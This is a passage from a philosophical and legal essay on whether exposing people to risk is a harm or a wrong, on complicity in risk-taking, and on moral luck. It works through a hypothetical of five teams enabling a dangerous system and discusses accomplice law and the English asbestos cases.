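If the draw is genuinely random, nothing can predict it perfectly, and Adam's guardian should be willing to pay, but her purpose would be to stop Adam from being shot. If the machine then draws a different number, she has no reason to wish, for Adam's sake, that the balls had never tumbled. By contrast, if he had been in pain while they tumbled, she would wish that he had been spared the pain.

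The same doubt applies to evidential probability, which is how strongly the evidence supports a claim, rather than a person's belief or a chance in the world. The 10% in the original story is a probability of this kind. It was a good reason for the builder to leave the system off, but it didn't itself make anyone's life go worse.

### Counting the harm twice

Treating risk as a harm causes another problem when the threatened outcome happens. Bowen imagines someone who exposes one person to a 50% risk of electrocution and another to a 25% risk of the same harm, and both are electrocuted. To illustrate, he sets the harm of electrocution at 100 and multiplies it by the probability to get the harm of each risk.

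| | Person at 50% risk | Person at 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of being at risk | 50 | 25 |
| Harm of electrocution | 100 | 100 |
| **Total if we add them** | **150** | **125** |
| **Total if electrocution absorbs the risk harm** | **100** | **100** |
| What electrocution then adds | 50 | 75 |

If we add the harms, the first person comes out worse off, although both suffered the same shock. The result is even stranger if lightning replaces the attacker. Two people struck by identical bolts have surely suffered equally, even if one was standing in a more dangerous field.

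Finkelstein replies that the outcome harm absorbs the risk harm, which makes the totals equal. Bowen points out that, on this view, electrocution makes the first person only 50 worse off than if she had faced the risk without being electrocuted, and the second person 75 worse off, so the same shock does less damage to someone who was more likely to get it. Bowen also sees no good reason why a risk harm should remain if the outcome doesn't occur but disappear if it does.

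The same puzzle arises with catastrophes. Suppose two projects each kill everyone, one after creating a 1% probability of doing so and the other after creating a 50% probability. The outcome for the victims is the same. The people behind the second project may still have treated everyone worse, and Bowen thinks we can say so as long as we don't explain it by saying the victims suffered an extra harm.

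### Taking away one team

Suppose that all these objections fail, and a 10% probability of death is a harm to everyone who faces it. It still doesn't follow that any of the five teams harmed anybody. Bowen uses a standard comparative account, on which an event harms a person if and only if she is worse off than she would have been without it. When we apply this account to the teams, we get:

1. Facing a 10% probability of death is a harm.
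2. A team's publication harmed someone only if she would have been better off without it.
3. Without any one of the publications, the builder would still have had four components, and everyone would have faced the same 10%.
4. So no team's publication harmed anyone.

The difference-making test has the same problem here as in Tom's case. It implied that nobody at the lake contributed to Robinson's death, and now it implies that no team harmed anyone by putting them at risk. By contrast, each of the ten teams with independent experiments raised everyone's probability of death by about 0.9 percentage points, so if risk is a harm, each team did a little harm to everyone.

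A defender of the Risk Harm Thesis could give up the comparative account, which has difficulties anyway. In a standard example that Bowen mentions, Ann shoots Beth, but if Ann hadn't, Anna would have. Ann plainly harms Beth, although Beth is no worse off than she would have been if Ann hadn't shot her. So perhaps one person can harm another by helping to produce a bad condition that the victim would have been in anyway.

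On that approach, each team contributed to the harm because its publication was a necessary element of a set that was sufficient for the 10% risk. But we need this test to connect the teams with the risk whether or not the risk is a harm, and calling it a harm doesn't strengthen that connection.

### Wronging people without harming them

Another explanation is that the housemate wronged the sleeping woman, even if she did not harm her, by treating her in a way she had a right not to be treated.

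We can wrong people without leaving them worse off. Suppose an airline attendant takes a dislike to a passenger and won't let her board. The airplane crashes and everyone on it dies. The attendant has saved her life by accident, but he still had no right to turn her away.

Smith points out that Russian roulette has the usual signs of infringing someone's rights. No amount of pleasure could justify it. The victim or a bystander may use force to prevent it, and the state may punish it afterwards. We can recognise these signs without deciding whether being at risk made the victim's life worse.

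Steigleder explains how a right against harm can lead to a right against risk. If you have a duty not to injure me, the chance that your act will injure me is relevant to that duty. You usually can't know in advance that an act will injure me, so my right would protect me very little if you could ignore every danger short of certainty. I therefore also have a right that you not expose me to such dangers without a sufficient reason.

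In Steigleder's example, two men enter a room and find a pistol on a table. Neither knows whether it is loaded. One of them aims it at the other and pulls the trigger, but the magazine is empty, so nothing happens and nobody was ever in danger. Steigleder holds that the man still should not have pulled the trigger, even if the other man never notices, because a reasonable person would have had to assume that the pistol might be loaded.

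Steigleder's argument fits the original story of the five teams well, since the absence of a flaw is like the absence of a bullet. In both cases everyone was already safe, but the people involved didn't know this and so weren't entitled to rely on it.

Bowen suggests a different basis for the right. Besides a right not to be harmed, we may have a right that others not act in ways that could easily have harmed us. He borrows Timothy Williamson's example of two balls, one in a hole and the other balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither falls, but only the ball in the hole is safe. On this proposal, the housemate violated the woman's rights because the bullet could easily have been in the chamber the housemate fired.

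This works for the revolver, but less well for hidden technical facts. If a system would have been flawed only if a mathematical conjecture was false, and the conjecture was true, the system couldn't have killed anyone. But a builder who thought the conjecture had a 10% chance of being false would still have been wrong to switch the system on. An account based on the evidence seems better for such cases.

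### Rights against risk and the problem of driving

A right not to be put at risk would seem to forbid even careful driving, because a careful driver might still hit a pedestrian. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose work shaped much of this debate, saw the appeal of such a right but denied that we have one.

One response is that we have a right only against risks above some threshold. David McCarthy gives a counterexample. A man can tip a toxic chemical into a pond, which creates a one in a thousand risk to his only neighbour. Or he can tip it into a river used by a million people, each of whom then faces an independent risk of one in a million. The probability that he harms somebody is about 63% if he uses the river. But if the threshold lies between the two individual risks, only using the pond infringes anybody's rights.

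A similar problem arises when many people create the risk. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and ten teams each expose everyone to an independent 1% probability of death. No team's act reaches the threshold, although together they create a risk of 9.6%. If the right applies only to separate acts, a group could create as much risk as it liked by dividing the work into small enough pieces.

McCarthy holds that we have a right against every risk, however small, but that people may sometimes permissibly infringe it. If you suddenly fall ill and can survive only by taking a drug from someone's large supply without asking, taking it infringes the owner's rights but is still permissible. Thomson distinguishes such infringements from *violations* of a right, which nothing justifies. On this view, careful driving infringes other people's rights but doesn't violate them.

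Smith objects that a right against even tiny risks would be too weak, since wanting toast would be enough to justify infringing it by exposing a neighbour to a slight risk of fire. Smith instead proposes a right against high normic risk, which applies to playing Russian roulette on someone but not to making toast.

McCarthy, following a suggestion of Thomson's, proposes that Russian roulette is worse than making toast because the player intends to impose the risk. If so, most contributors to catastrophic risks would be acting less badly than the player, since they don't want anyone to be in danger. But an example of Smith's suggests that intention isn't the right explanation. A man with a broken toaster is offered toast if he plays Russian roulette with his neighbour, and he accepts. He only wants the toast, but that hardly makes his behaviour better.

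Steigleder holds that people have a right not to be put at risk *without sufficient reasons*. They also have a right, within limits, to do things that create risks for others, because a general ban on creating risks would leave nobody free to do very much. So a careful driver doesn't infringe anyone's rights, but someone who races through a village for fun does. The disadvantage of this view is that we can't tell whether an act infringes the right until we know which reasons are sufficient.

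The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that exposing people to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Pedestrians face some danger from cars, but they also benefit from deliveries and ambulances, and many of them drive too. The housemate can't offer the sleeping woman any such justification. To meet this condition, the five teams would have to show that everyone they endangered could expect to benefit, and that the benefits were worth a 10% probability of death, which would be very hard.

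### What the contributors need to have done

We can now state the objection to the five teams without claiming that risk is a harm:

1. Exposing everyone to a 10% probability of death without sufficient reason wrongs them, even if nobody dies or finds out.
2. Switching on the system exposed everyone to that probability, and there was no sufficient reason to do it.
3. Each team contributed to the exposure, because its publication was a necessary element of a set sufficient for the 10% risk.
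4. So each team contributed to a wrong.

This argument avoids the double-counting problem. If everyone had died, the people responsible would have wronged the victims by taking the risk, but we wouldn't have to count that wrong as a further loss on top of their deaths. The argument also doesn't require that any team made anyone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Someone who agrees with Jackson that only the difference an act makes is morally important will reject step 4 or deny that it matters. But calling the risk a harm wouldn't persuade them either, as the comparative account shows.

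Asking whether a risk wrongs people, rather than whether it harms them, also makes it easier to allow for good reasons for imposing it. As Bowen notes, a person who justifiably defends herself still harms her attacker. If risk is a harm, everyone who helps to run an ambulance service contributes to harming pedestrians, even though the service is worth having. On the account based on wrongs, a justified risk wrongs nobody, so the people who contribute to it do not contribute to a wrong. The dispute about a team's conduct then rightly depends partly on whether the reasons for taking the risk were good enough.

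Whether the teams should also owe money is a separate question. In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) argues that if liability requires harm, imposing a risk in the frequency sense should be neither a tort nor a crime. McCarthy thinks people can owe compensation for imposing a risk even if they harmed nobody. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend McCarthy's theory against Perry and Arthur Ripstein, who had argued that closely related ideas are incompatible with central features of negligence law.

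The argument also doesn't show that each team wronged everyone in the way the builder did. The builder decided to switch on the system, while the teams only published components. If the builder lacked a sufficient reason to take the risk, the teams contributed to the builder's wrong, and how much blame they deserve may depend on what they knew about the builder's plans.

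## Helping someone else impose a risk, in morality and in law

If the builder wronged everyone by exposing them to a 10% chance of death, the five teams seem complicit, like someone who gives a bank robber a floor plan. Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong committed mainly by someone else. Lawyers call the main wrongdoer the principal and the helper an accomplice.

### Knowing contributions

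Lepora and Goodin, who proposed the idea of a potentially essential contribution, define complicity in causal terms. As Katz reports their view, an act is complicit if and only if it makes a causal contribution to another agent's wrongdoing. The helper is morally responsible for it if:

1. the act was neither involuntary nor accidental; and
2. the helper believed, or should have believed, that the principal was doing or planning something wrong and that the act would contribute to it.

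A helper can be complicit without wanting the wrong to happen. Someone who meets these conditions even minimally must justify their help morally, but may be able to do so, since a complicit act can still be right on balance.

Katz applies the definition to shopping. Aisha buys a dress at a market stall from Bob, who owns the enslaved children who made it and would notice a lost sale. Carla buys a similar dress from Big Box, a national chain that would stop stocking the dresses only if fewer than ten thousand people bought them. A million other people buy them. Katz concludes that Carla is complicit too, because her purchase belongs to a sufficient set of purchases. If complicity required making a difference, Aisha could avoid it by buying from Big Box instead, which is hard to believe. But Carla's contribution is tiny, and Katz doesn't think complicity alone can show that buying from such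 companies is usually wrong all things considered.

The five teams are in a much worse position than Carla. The builder needed three components, so each team supplied a large part of what the builder used.

### When the exposure is the wrong

The definition does not require an injury. If the principal's wrong is killing people, nobody can be complicit in it until someone dies. But if the wrong is exposing people to a risk without sufficient reason, the principal commits it as soon as those people are exposed. The builder committed this wrong when the system came on, and each team had already contributed to it. Both remain true even if someone later discovers that the system was sound.

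This also changes what the teams must have believed to be complicit. A team that put the probability of catastrophe at 10% thought everyone would probably live. That would be a partial defence to a charge of complicity in killing, but it is no defence to a charge of complicity in imposing the risk, because the team could see that the builder was going to expose everyone to a 10% risk. A team that couldn't have foreseen that anyone would combine the components is not complicit, although it contributed to the same risk.

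Complicity also requires a principal. In the version of the story where the builder never finds the money to finish the system, the teams contributed to a 5% probability of catastrophe, but the builder never switched anything on. The builder therefore exposed no one to the risk, and the teams had no act of exposure to be complicit in. If publishing was wrong in that version, each team was reckless on its own account. Similarly, if ten teams each run a separate dangerous experiment, each team is a principal.

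Sometimes the helper is the only wrongdoer. Suppose a supplier knows that its valve is cracked, but the builder has every reason to think the valve is sound. The builder does nothing wrong by using it, so the supplier can't be an accomplice. We should say instead that the supplier itself exposed people to the risk, with the builder as its unwitting instrument.

### Complicity in risk assessment

In *Analyzing Complicity in Risk*, Busby (2008) proposes that risk assessors examine complicity explicitly, alongside the usual probabilities. When a railway company decides how much to spend on fences, it may estimate how often people trespass and how often trespassers die. It doesn't usually ask how complicit the trespassers are in the danger to themselves, or whether children are less complicit than adults. Busby thinks assessors should ask because such questions already influence what people consider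 a fair level of protection.

The first basis for complicity in Busby's framework is causation. A person without whom the risk couldn't exist is more complicit than someone who adds a little to it. How much causation matters depends on what the person knew. Busby discusses a man who supplied a handgun and ammunition to the killers at Columbine High School. A court convicted him only under a narrow law about gun sales to minors, but Busby finds it hard to accept that he had no moral complicity, since anyone can imagine what a gun might do. A person who intends to increase a risk is also more complicit than one who merely foresees the increase.

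Another basis for complicity is choice. Someone who takes a ferry to work when she could have driven is more complicit in the danger she faces than a commuter with no other route. The last basis is benefit. Manufacturers put brominated flame retardants in furniture because of a successful campaign against house fires, and scientists now suspect the chemicals are toxic. People who demand a ban without mentioning the fires overlook the protection they gained from the risk.

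Busby's notion of complicity is much wider than Lepora and Goodin's. Busby even finds a weak form of complicity in a passenger who can't swim when a boat capsizes, though the passenger has done nothing voluntary that Lepora and Goodin could count. Someone who benefits from a risk may not have contributed to it. The ferry passenger raises the chance that she'll be on board if the ferry sinks without raising the chance that it sinks.

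Busby deliberately makes the analysis broad to expose people's assumptions about responsibility, and doesn't expect it to produce an agreed score. That may help with a safety budget, but only causation is directly relevant to who contributed to a risk. Knowledge and choice affect how much we should hold the contribution against someone, and benefit may affect what they owe to others. Even if the builder's system would have cured diseases, the future patients who stood to benefit would not have been accomplices in building it.

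### A single chance of life

Criminal courts have long had to decide how much an accomplice must contribute. The best-known case is from Alabama in the 1890s. Judge Tally's brothers-in-law, the Skeltons, were riding after a man named Ross to kill him. According to Quimbee's study guide, *State v. Tally*, a relative of Ross sent a telegram to warn him that four armed men were chasing him. Tally then telegraphed Huddleston, the operator in Stevenson, and told him not to let Ross get away and to say nothing. Huddleston could have warned Ross before Ross stepped out of his carriage, but didn't. Three of the Skeltons shot at Ross from a distance, and when he escaped behind a building, the fourth killed him.

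The court held that Tally was an accomplice to murder, although Ross might have died even if he had read the warning. It didn't matter that the Skeltons knew nothing of Tally's help, as a Californian court noted in a 1989 passage that the legal research service Alexi reproduces. The prosecution didn't have to prove that Ross would otherwise have lived, only that Tally had "deprived him of a single chance at life". In *Criminal Liability for Loss of a Chance*, Johnson quotes those words as the test for accomplices.

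Johnson connects this test with homicide cases that have no accomplice. In one, the defendant kidnapped a man who had already been shot, which reduced the man's chances of survival. Appellate courts have upheld convictions in such cases, although the most anyone could say was that the victim *might* have lived. Johnson suggests that in each case the defendant made some other danger worse, and tentatively uses sufficient sets to explain the verdicts. On this explanation, the defendant contributed to a process that led to the death, even if that process might have killed the victim anyway.

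That explanation fails if the gunshot wound was certain to kill the man, whatever a hospital could have done. The wound was then sufficient by itself, and no sufficient set of conditions needs the kidnapping. Saying that he might have lived would only express the doctors' uncertainty. In such a case, the prosecution can prove only that the defendant contributed to a risk of death, judged from the medical evidence, and that the death then occurred. The courts treat these two facts together as homicide.

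### Help that did no work

Tally's telegram had an effect, because Huddleston kept the warning back. Other attempts to help with a crime have no effect on it. Suppose a woman leans a ladder against a house so that a burglar can climb in through a window, but he finds the front door open and never sees the ladder. She made a burglary more likely when she put the ladder there, but it played no part in the burglary that took place.

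In *Causing, aiding, and the superfluity of accomplice liability*, the American legal theorist Michael Moore distinguishes accomplices who truly cause the crime from several other kinds, including "chance-raising accomplices" like her. He thinks accomplice liability is superfluous for anyone who truly causes the crime, since the law could convict that person as a principal. Liability for chance-raisers needs a separate explanation because they make the crime more likely without contributing to it.

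Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, replies that such people aren't accomplices. He holds that every accomplice causally contributes to what the principal does, and that someone whose help had no effect has at most tried and failed to be an accomplice. He thinks American law convicts them as accomplices either out of confusion or by deliberately stretching the category for some other purpose.

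Gardner also denies that accomplices who do have an effect are simply principals. He argues that if one person's act causes a second person to cause a death, the first person has causally contributed to the death but has not necessarily caused it. The principal contributes directly, and the accomplice does so by contributing to the principal's action. Gardner sees this difference as part of the structure of rational agency, because each of us is directly responsible for our own actions and indirectly responsible for other people's, so far as ours contribute to them. The builder and the teams fit this description well, since the builder exposed everyone to the risk and the teams contributed to the builder's doing so.

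Even if complicity is always causal, as Gardner claims, someone can be complicit in a risk that never leads to harm. It depends on what the accomplice is supposed to have contributed to. The woman with the ladder contributed to a risk of burglary but not to the burglary, so Gardner is right that she isn't an accomplice to burglary. If the principal's wrong is imposing a risk, we should ask whether the help contributed to imposing it. When four teams publish and a server fault destroys the fifth team's file, the fifth team is like the woman with the ladder. The other four teams' components went into a system that the builder switched on, so their contributions were causal in the ordinary sense, even though nobody died.

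### Reckless help

The five teams did not publish to get anyone killed, or even to expose anyone to a risk. They can still be complicit on Lepora and Goodin's definition, but criminal law usually requires more. In many American states, an accomplice must act with the purpose of helping the crime, and knowing or suspecting what the principal plans is not enough.

A person who recklessly causes a death can be guilty of manslaughter, but a person who recklessly helps someone else to cause a death is generally guilty of nothing. Kadish (1997), in *Reckless Complicity*, finds this difference puzzling. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that grossly departs from what a law-abiding person would do. Moriarty calls it "compound recklessness" when one person's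 heedlessness helps another to commit a reckless offence.

In Kadish's main example, adapted from the legal scholar Glanville Williams, a father gives his car keys to his son, a learner driver who he knows takes wild risks, and asks him to buy petrol. The son goes for a joyride, drives recklessly and kills someone. Williams had argued of a version without the death that the father only failed to prevent the offence, and that being reckless with keys is different from driving recklessly. Kadish replies that the father supplied the means and took an unjustified risk with the lives of the same people his son endangered. Since an accomplice never does exactly what the principal does, Kadish argues, it is enough that he is at fault in an equivalent way.

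This argument works only if the principal's crime is a crime of recklessness. Kadish compares two coaches of pistol teams. One chooses a practice area next to a footpath, and a student's stray bullet kills a walker. The other chooses a safe area but ignores a substantial risk that one of her students will use the session to murder someone he has threatened, and the student does so. Both coaches are reckless, and Kadish would accept a manslaughter conviction for either. But the second coach is not guilty of murder, because she didn't intend anyone to die.

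One objection to punishing reckless helpers is that it would make ordinary life too legally risky, since taxi drivers and bartenders would have to worry about what their customers might do next. Kadish thinks a strict standard of recklessness would mostly answer this objection, because a bartender who merely suspects that someone may drive home drunk hasn't grossly departed from normal conduct. He also points out that the harm becomes less likely with each extra person who has to act before it can occur, until the risk is no longer substantial enough for recklessness.

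Kadish thinks the law's deeper reason is an ethic of individualism, the view that other people's crimes are not our business unless we intend to help. He finds this ethic questionable, but he still opposes a general law against reckless complicity because he thinks America already overuses criminal punishment.

Any such law would also need to exclude trivial help, such as showing an arsonist how to fasten a seat belt. The first draft of the Model Penal Code would have punished knowing help only when it "substantially facilitates" the crime, partly because criminals can easily get minor assistance elsewhere. But the builder could also have easily replaced any one of the five teams' components, since two were spare. If help is insubstantial whenever someone else would have supplied it, none of the teams helped substantially, and we are back to the difference-making test. It would be better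 to ask how much of the work each component did.

English courts were once more willing to convict accomplices because they had foreseen a crime. In *Hyde* (1991), three people attacked a man who died, and the prosecution couldn't prove who struck the fatal blow. The court held that all three could be guilty of murder if they had foreseen that one of them might kill him. The UK Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Jogee* (2016). An accomplice in England must now intend to assist or encourage the crime, and foresight is only evidence of that intention.

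### Crimes that need no injury

A person can be an accomplice to a crime of endangerment even if nobody gets hurt. Many crimes consist of creating a danger, and Moore includes reckless endangerment among the offences that don't require the defendant to cause the harm the law is meant to prevent. The usual rules on accomplices apply to these crimes. If a man gives his drunk friend her car keys so that she can drive home, he is an accomplice to drink-driving once she sets off, even if she arrives without hitting anything.

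Kadish discusses an English case of this sort, *Blakely* (1991). A woman secretly put vodka in a man's tonic water. She planned to tell him afterwards, so that he would stay the night with her instead of driving, but he left before she could. A court convicted him of driving with excess alcohol and her of procuring the offence. The appeal court overturned her conviction because the trial court had wrongly assumed that she could be guilty without intending him to drive. It also suggested that recklessness might have been enough for a charge of aiding and abetting, though this is hard to reconcile with *Jogee*. Her guilt never depended on whether he had injured anyone.

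The Model Penal Code goes further and makes it a crime to recklessly risk a catastrophe. If the builder's conduct fell under such a law, a team that published for the purpose of getting the system switched on could be an accomplice, even though the system turned out to be harmless. A team that was only reckless about what the builder would do could not be an accomplice because, as Kadish reads the code, it punishes recklessly risking a catastrophe but not recklessly leading someone else to risk one.

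### Asbestos and the unknown employer

Criminal law can therefore hold a helper responsible for a risk that never led to harm. The civil law of negligence, which deals with compensation, came close to making defendants pay for the risk itself in a series of English cases about mesothelioma. This fatal cancer, usually of the lining of the lungs, can appear decades after someone breathes in asbestos.

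Normally, a claimant has to show that the injury would probably not have occurred without the defendant's negligence. Suppose a man develops mesothelioma after two employers negligently exposed him to equal amounts of asbestos. The disease probably results from a single exposure, but nobody can tell which. Each employer's dust is 50% likely to be the cause, so he can't prove his case against either, although one of them almost certainly made him ill.

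In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, made an exception that lets a worker in this position sue any employer who materially increased the risk of the disease. Lord Bingham conceded that an employer might have to pay for harm it hadn't caused, but thought it more unjust to leave the victims with nothing. He added that under the normal rule, an employer could escape all mesothelioma claims by hiring only workers whom someone else had already exposed.

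These cases resemble the two bombers in the station more than the fifty-one people at Robinson's lake. Each employer contributed to the risk, but probably only one contributed to the disease. In the next major case, *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd*, the trial judge said that either employer's conduct would have been sufficient to produce the disease. Lord Hoffmann corrected him when the House of Lords decided the case in 2006, noting that if that had been true, no exception would have been needed. Nobody knew whether Corus's asbestos had contributed to the illness at all.

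Mr Barker had breathed in asbestos during two jobs and later while working for himself as a plasterer. His first employer was insolvent. The House of Lords had to decide whether the exception still applied when the victim was responsible for some of the exposure, and whether Corus had to pay all the compensation.

Lord Hoffmann answered yes to the first question, but he insisted that all the possible causes must have operated in the same way. The exception therefore doesn't help a man whose lung cancer may have come from asbestos or from smoking. Nor would it have helped the baby in an earlier case who lost his sight after a doctor negligently gave him too much oxygen, because four other, quite different conditions could have caused his blindness.

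On the second question, he reasoned that if Corus was liable because it had created a risk, the damage it had caused was the creation of that risk. Although a case of mesothelioma is indivisible, chances can be divided, just as someone who buys a whole book of raffle tickets has a bigger chance of the prize than someone who buys one. Each employer should therefore pay in proportion to its contribution to the risk. He thought this fairer to defendants who might not have caused the disease.

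Another claim in the same appeal shows how much was at stake. Four employers had exposed Mr Patterson to asbestos. Two of them, both insolvent and without solvent insurers, accounted for 83.22% of the time he was exposed. Smiths Dock and Vickers Armstrong accounted for the rest in roughly equal shares. Suppose the claim was worth £100,000 and time is a fair measure of risk.

| | Smiths Dock pays | Vickers Armstrong pays | Loss left with the family |
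|---|---|---|---|
| Each employer liable for its share of the risk | £8,390 | £8,390 | £83,220 |
| Each employer liable for everything | £50,000 | £50,000 | £0 |

In the second row, the family could collect the whole £100,000 from either firm, which could then recover half from the other. So the underlying question in *Barker* was who should bear the loss when some wrongdoers cannot pay.

The judges did not all accept Lord Hoffmann's explanation. Baroness Hale agreed that the employers should pay only their shares, but thought the damage was the disease. Lord Rodger dissented and would have made each employer liable for the full damages.

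### Parliament and the Supreme Court

Parliament reversed the result within three months. If an employer is liable for a victim's mesothelioma under the exception, section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006 makes that employer liable for all of the damage. The employer can still recover a contribution from the other liable employers, and a court can still reduce the award if the victim was partly at fault. The section applies only to mesothelioma, and it changes how much liable employers pay without changing which employers are liable.

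The Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords in 2009, then applied the two rules together. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), a woman had breathed in small amounts of asbestos at the factory where she worked, and otherwise only the traces found in ordinary air. The factory had raised her risk by 18%, from about 24 to about 28 in a million. On those figures, the factory's asbestos was only about 15% likely to have caused her illness, but the employer had to pay in full. The court refused to require proof that an employer had at least doubled the risk.

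In *Durham v BAI* (2012), insurers argued that their policies covered employers who *caused* a disease, and that employers liable under *Fairchild* had caused only a risk. The majority rejected this argument, which would have left many victims without compensation. Lord Mance pointed out that if the risk were the injury, everyone an employer had exposed could sue, even those who never became ill, which was plainly not the law. Lord Phillips dissented because he thought *Barker* had made the employers liable for creating a risk.

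*Barker* still has some force where the Act doesn't apply. *International Energy Group v Zurich* (2015) came from Guernsey, which has no equivalent of section 3. The court held that an insurer that had covered an employer for six of the twenty-seven years of exposure had to pay only about 22% of the compensation.

### The workers who were not ill

Lord Mance's point was true of *Barker* itself. Lord Hoffmann described the damage as a risk, but he applied the exception only to people who had developed mesothelioma, so a healthy worker who had faced the same risk had no claim.

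The House of Lords confirmed this in *Rothwell* (2007), only seventeen months after *Barker*, with Lord Hoffmann giving the leading judgment. The claimants' employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos, and they had developed pleural plaques, small areas of scarring on the lining of the lungs. Plaques almost never cause symptoms and don't turn into anything worse. But they are evidence of exposure, and so of an increased risk of mesothelioma, and the claimants were worried. The court held that none of this was damage, whether taken separately or together. The plaques did no noticeable harm, and neither the risk of a future disease nor anxiety about it was enough for a claim.

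The Scottish Parliament disagreed with the outcome and passed a law in 2009 that allows people with plaques to sue. The law counts the plaques themselves as an injury, but not the risk, so a Scottish worker who faces the same risk without plaques still has no claim.

The courts have been reluctant to compensate lost chances in medicine too. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's negligent delay in diagnosing cancer reduced a patient's chance of surviving for ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords narrowly rejected his claim for the lost chance. Lord Hoffmann later explained in *Barker* that the court had feared the *Fairchild* exception would spread to all of medical negligence, and that there was no conceptual objection to treating a lost chance as damage.

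### Whether a risk can be damage

The legal scholar Gemma Turton argues that there *is* a conceptual objection, because risk cannot coherently count as damage in negligence. The philosophical arguments against treating risk as a harm support her, and *Barker* adds two difficulties. If the risk is the damage, the damage should be complete when the exposure ends. Yet the claimant has to wait for a disease that, on this account, isn't part of the damage.

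The other difficulty is that *Barker* doesn't measure the risk that the worker faced. Suppose each of two employers adds one in a thousand to a worker's probability of mesothelioma. If he becomes ill, each employer pays half his compensation, because there is a 50% probability that its dust was responsible. That 50% is the probability that a particular employer caused a disease that has already occurred, whereas the risk that the employer imposed was one in a thousand. Lord Hoffmann acknowledged that the uncertainty in *Barker* was about the cause of a known outcome, but he saw no reason why a court couldn't quantify that too. He was right that a court can calculate the probability that an employer caused the disease, but calculating it doesn't make a risk of disease an injury.

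A defender of *Barker* can reply that proportional liability doesn't require treating risk as damage. Suppose the two employers expose the same thousand workers, about two of whom we can expect to become ill, and each illness warrants £100,000 in compensation. Under *Barker*, each employer pays half of each claim, or about £100,000 in total. If employers instead had to pay for the risk itself, each would owe every worker £100, which also comes to £100,000. But every worker would then get £200, whether or not they became ill.

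Compensating people only once they develop the disease therefore directs the money to those who have suffered a loss. The disease is the damage, and an employer's contribution to the risk connects the employer with the disease and determines its share of the compensation. This account is close to Baroness Hale's view and seems the best reply to Turton, although it gives up Lord Hoffmann's claim that the damage was the risk. The criminal cases about lost chances also use a contribution to a risk to connect the defendant with a harm that occurred.

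On this account, nobody could sue the five teams in negligence for the 10% risk alone. The system was harmless, so it caused no damage, and if it had had the flaw, nobody would have survived to bring a claim.

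## Blame when the catastrophe does not happen

The civil law of negligence offers no remedy against the five teams, whether everyone lives or everyone dies, because there would be no claimant in either case. We can blame people without a claimant, and we often do so for near misses. But we also tend to blame people less when the risks they created cause no harm, and it isn't clear that we should.

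Imagine two worlds that are alike until the builder switches the system on. In both, five teams have published their components after reading the same evidence, which put the probability of a deadly flaw at 10%. The system has the flaw in only one of the worlds, and everyone there dies, while everyone in the other lives. Are the teams in the world where everyone dies more to blame?

We have to judge blame for risking extinction from outside the world where extinction happens, because nobody there survives to blame anyone. If we had to wait for the extinction before blaming people for risking it, we could never blame them.

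### Luck in how things turn out

The same question arises about ordinary accidents. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) describes two men who drive home drunk in the snow. Hal skids into a tree, and Peter skids into a girl and kills her. In Massachusetts, where the story is set, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel set out the general problem in *Moral Luck* (1979). We think people are to blame only for what they can control. Yet we blame Peter more than Hal, even though neither man controlled whether a child was playing where he skidded. Luck in how an action turns out is called resultant luck. Nagel noticed that luck also affects our circumstances and our characters. If we ignore everything people don't control, there may be nothing left to blame them for. Nagel didn't think he had solved this problem.

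### Whether results add to blame

The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan deny that results affect blame. In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), they argue that people are culpable for choosing to impose risks, and that how culpable they are depends on how big they believed the risk was and on their reasons for taking it. On their view, if the teams in our two worlds had the same beliefs and reasons, they are equally culpable, and the flaw is irrelevant.

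The philosopher Michael Zimmerman agrees, and he also explains why this can seem wrong. In *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), he compares two gunmen who each fire at a man. One kills his target, but a passing bird stops the other's bullet. Zimmerman holds that the first gunman is to blame for *more things*, the death as well as the shooting, but is not *more to blame*.

Michael Moore, whose work on accomplices came up earlier, takes the opposite side, partly because he treats our emotions as evidence of what people deserve. Someone who carelessly kills a child feels much guiltier than someone who carelessly comes close to killing one, and we would think less of the first person if they didn't.

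Moore also argues that the appeal to control would mean that nobody is to blame for anything. It was partly luck that each team had a component to publish, and that its members grew up to be reckless rather than cautious. If luck in results can't affect blame, it seems that luck in these earlier matters can't either. He prefers an ordinary sense of control, in which a gunman who aims well and hits his target controls the death, even though a bird could have got in the way.

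Zimmerman accepts that earlier luck makes no difference to how blameworthy someone is, but he doesn't conclude that nobody is to blame. He thinks a person who would freely have done what someone else did, in the same circumstances, is just as blameworthy, even if there is nothing she is to blame *for*. Few people will accept the implication that a sixth team, which would have published if it had had a component, is as blameworthy as the five that published.

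Alexander and Ferzan can avoid this result because they are concerned with the choices people actually make. A team that knows about a 10% risk can respond by not publishing. Once the system is running, the team can't affect whether the flaw is there. This difference gives a reason to discount luck in results without discounting all luck, and it seems to be the best reply to Moore's second argument.

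His first argument faces a difficulty from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. However sorry the bystanders are, the driver will feel something they don't, which Williams called agent-regret. He thought we would have doubts about a driver who got over it too easily. Williams took this to show that what we have caused can matter to us beyond what we chose.

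But nobody thinks the lorry driver is to blame, and people will try to console him by saying he isn't. If a blameless person can feel terrible about a death, the extra anguish of a careless person who has killed someone may be agent-regret too, so it isn't good evidence that she deserves more blame than a careless person who was lucky.

David Lewis considered whether punishing people for results could be fair even if results don't affect what they deserve. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), he imagines a state that openly punishes by lottery. To adapt his idea, suppose that everyone who takes a 10% risk with other people's lives must draw one of ten straws, and only those who draw the short straw get a heavy sentence. Equally culpable people then face equal chances of punishment. Lewis points out that we already do something similar when we punish people more severely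 if their victims die, with the victim's fate taking the place of the straw. He was not sure whether such a lottery would be just.

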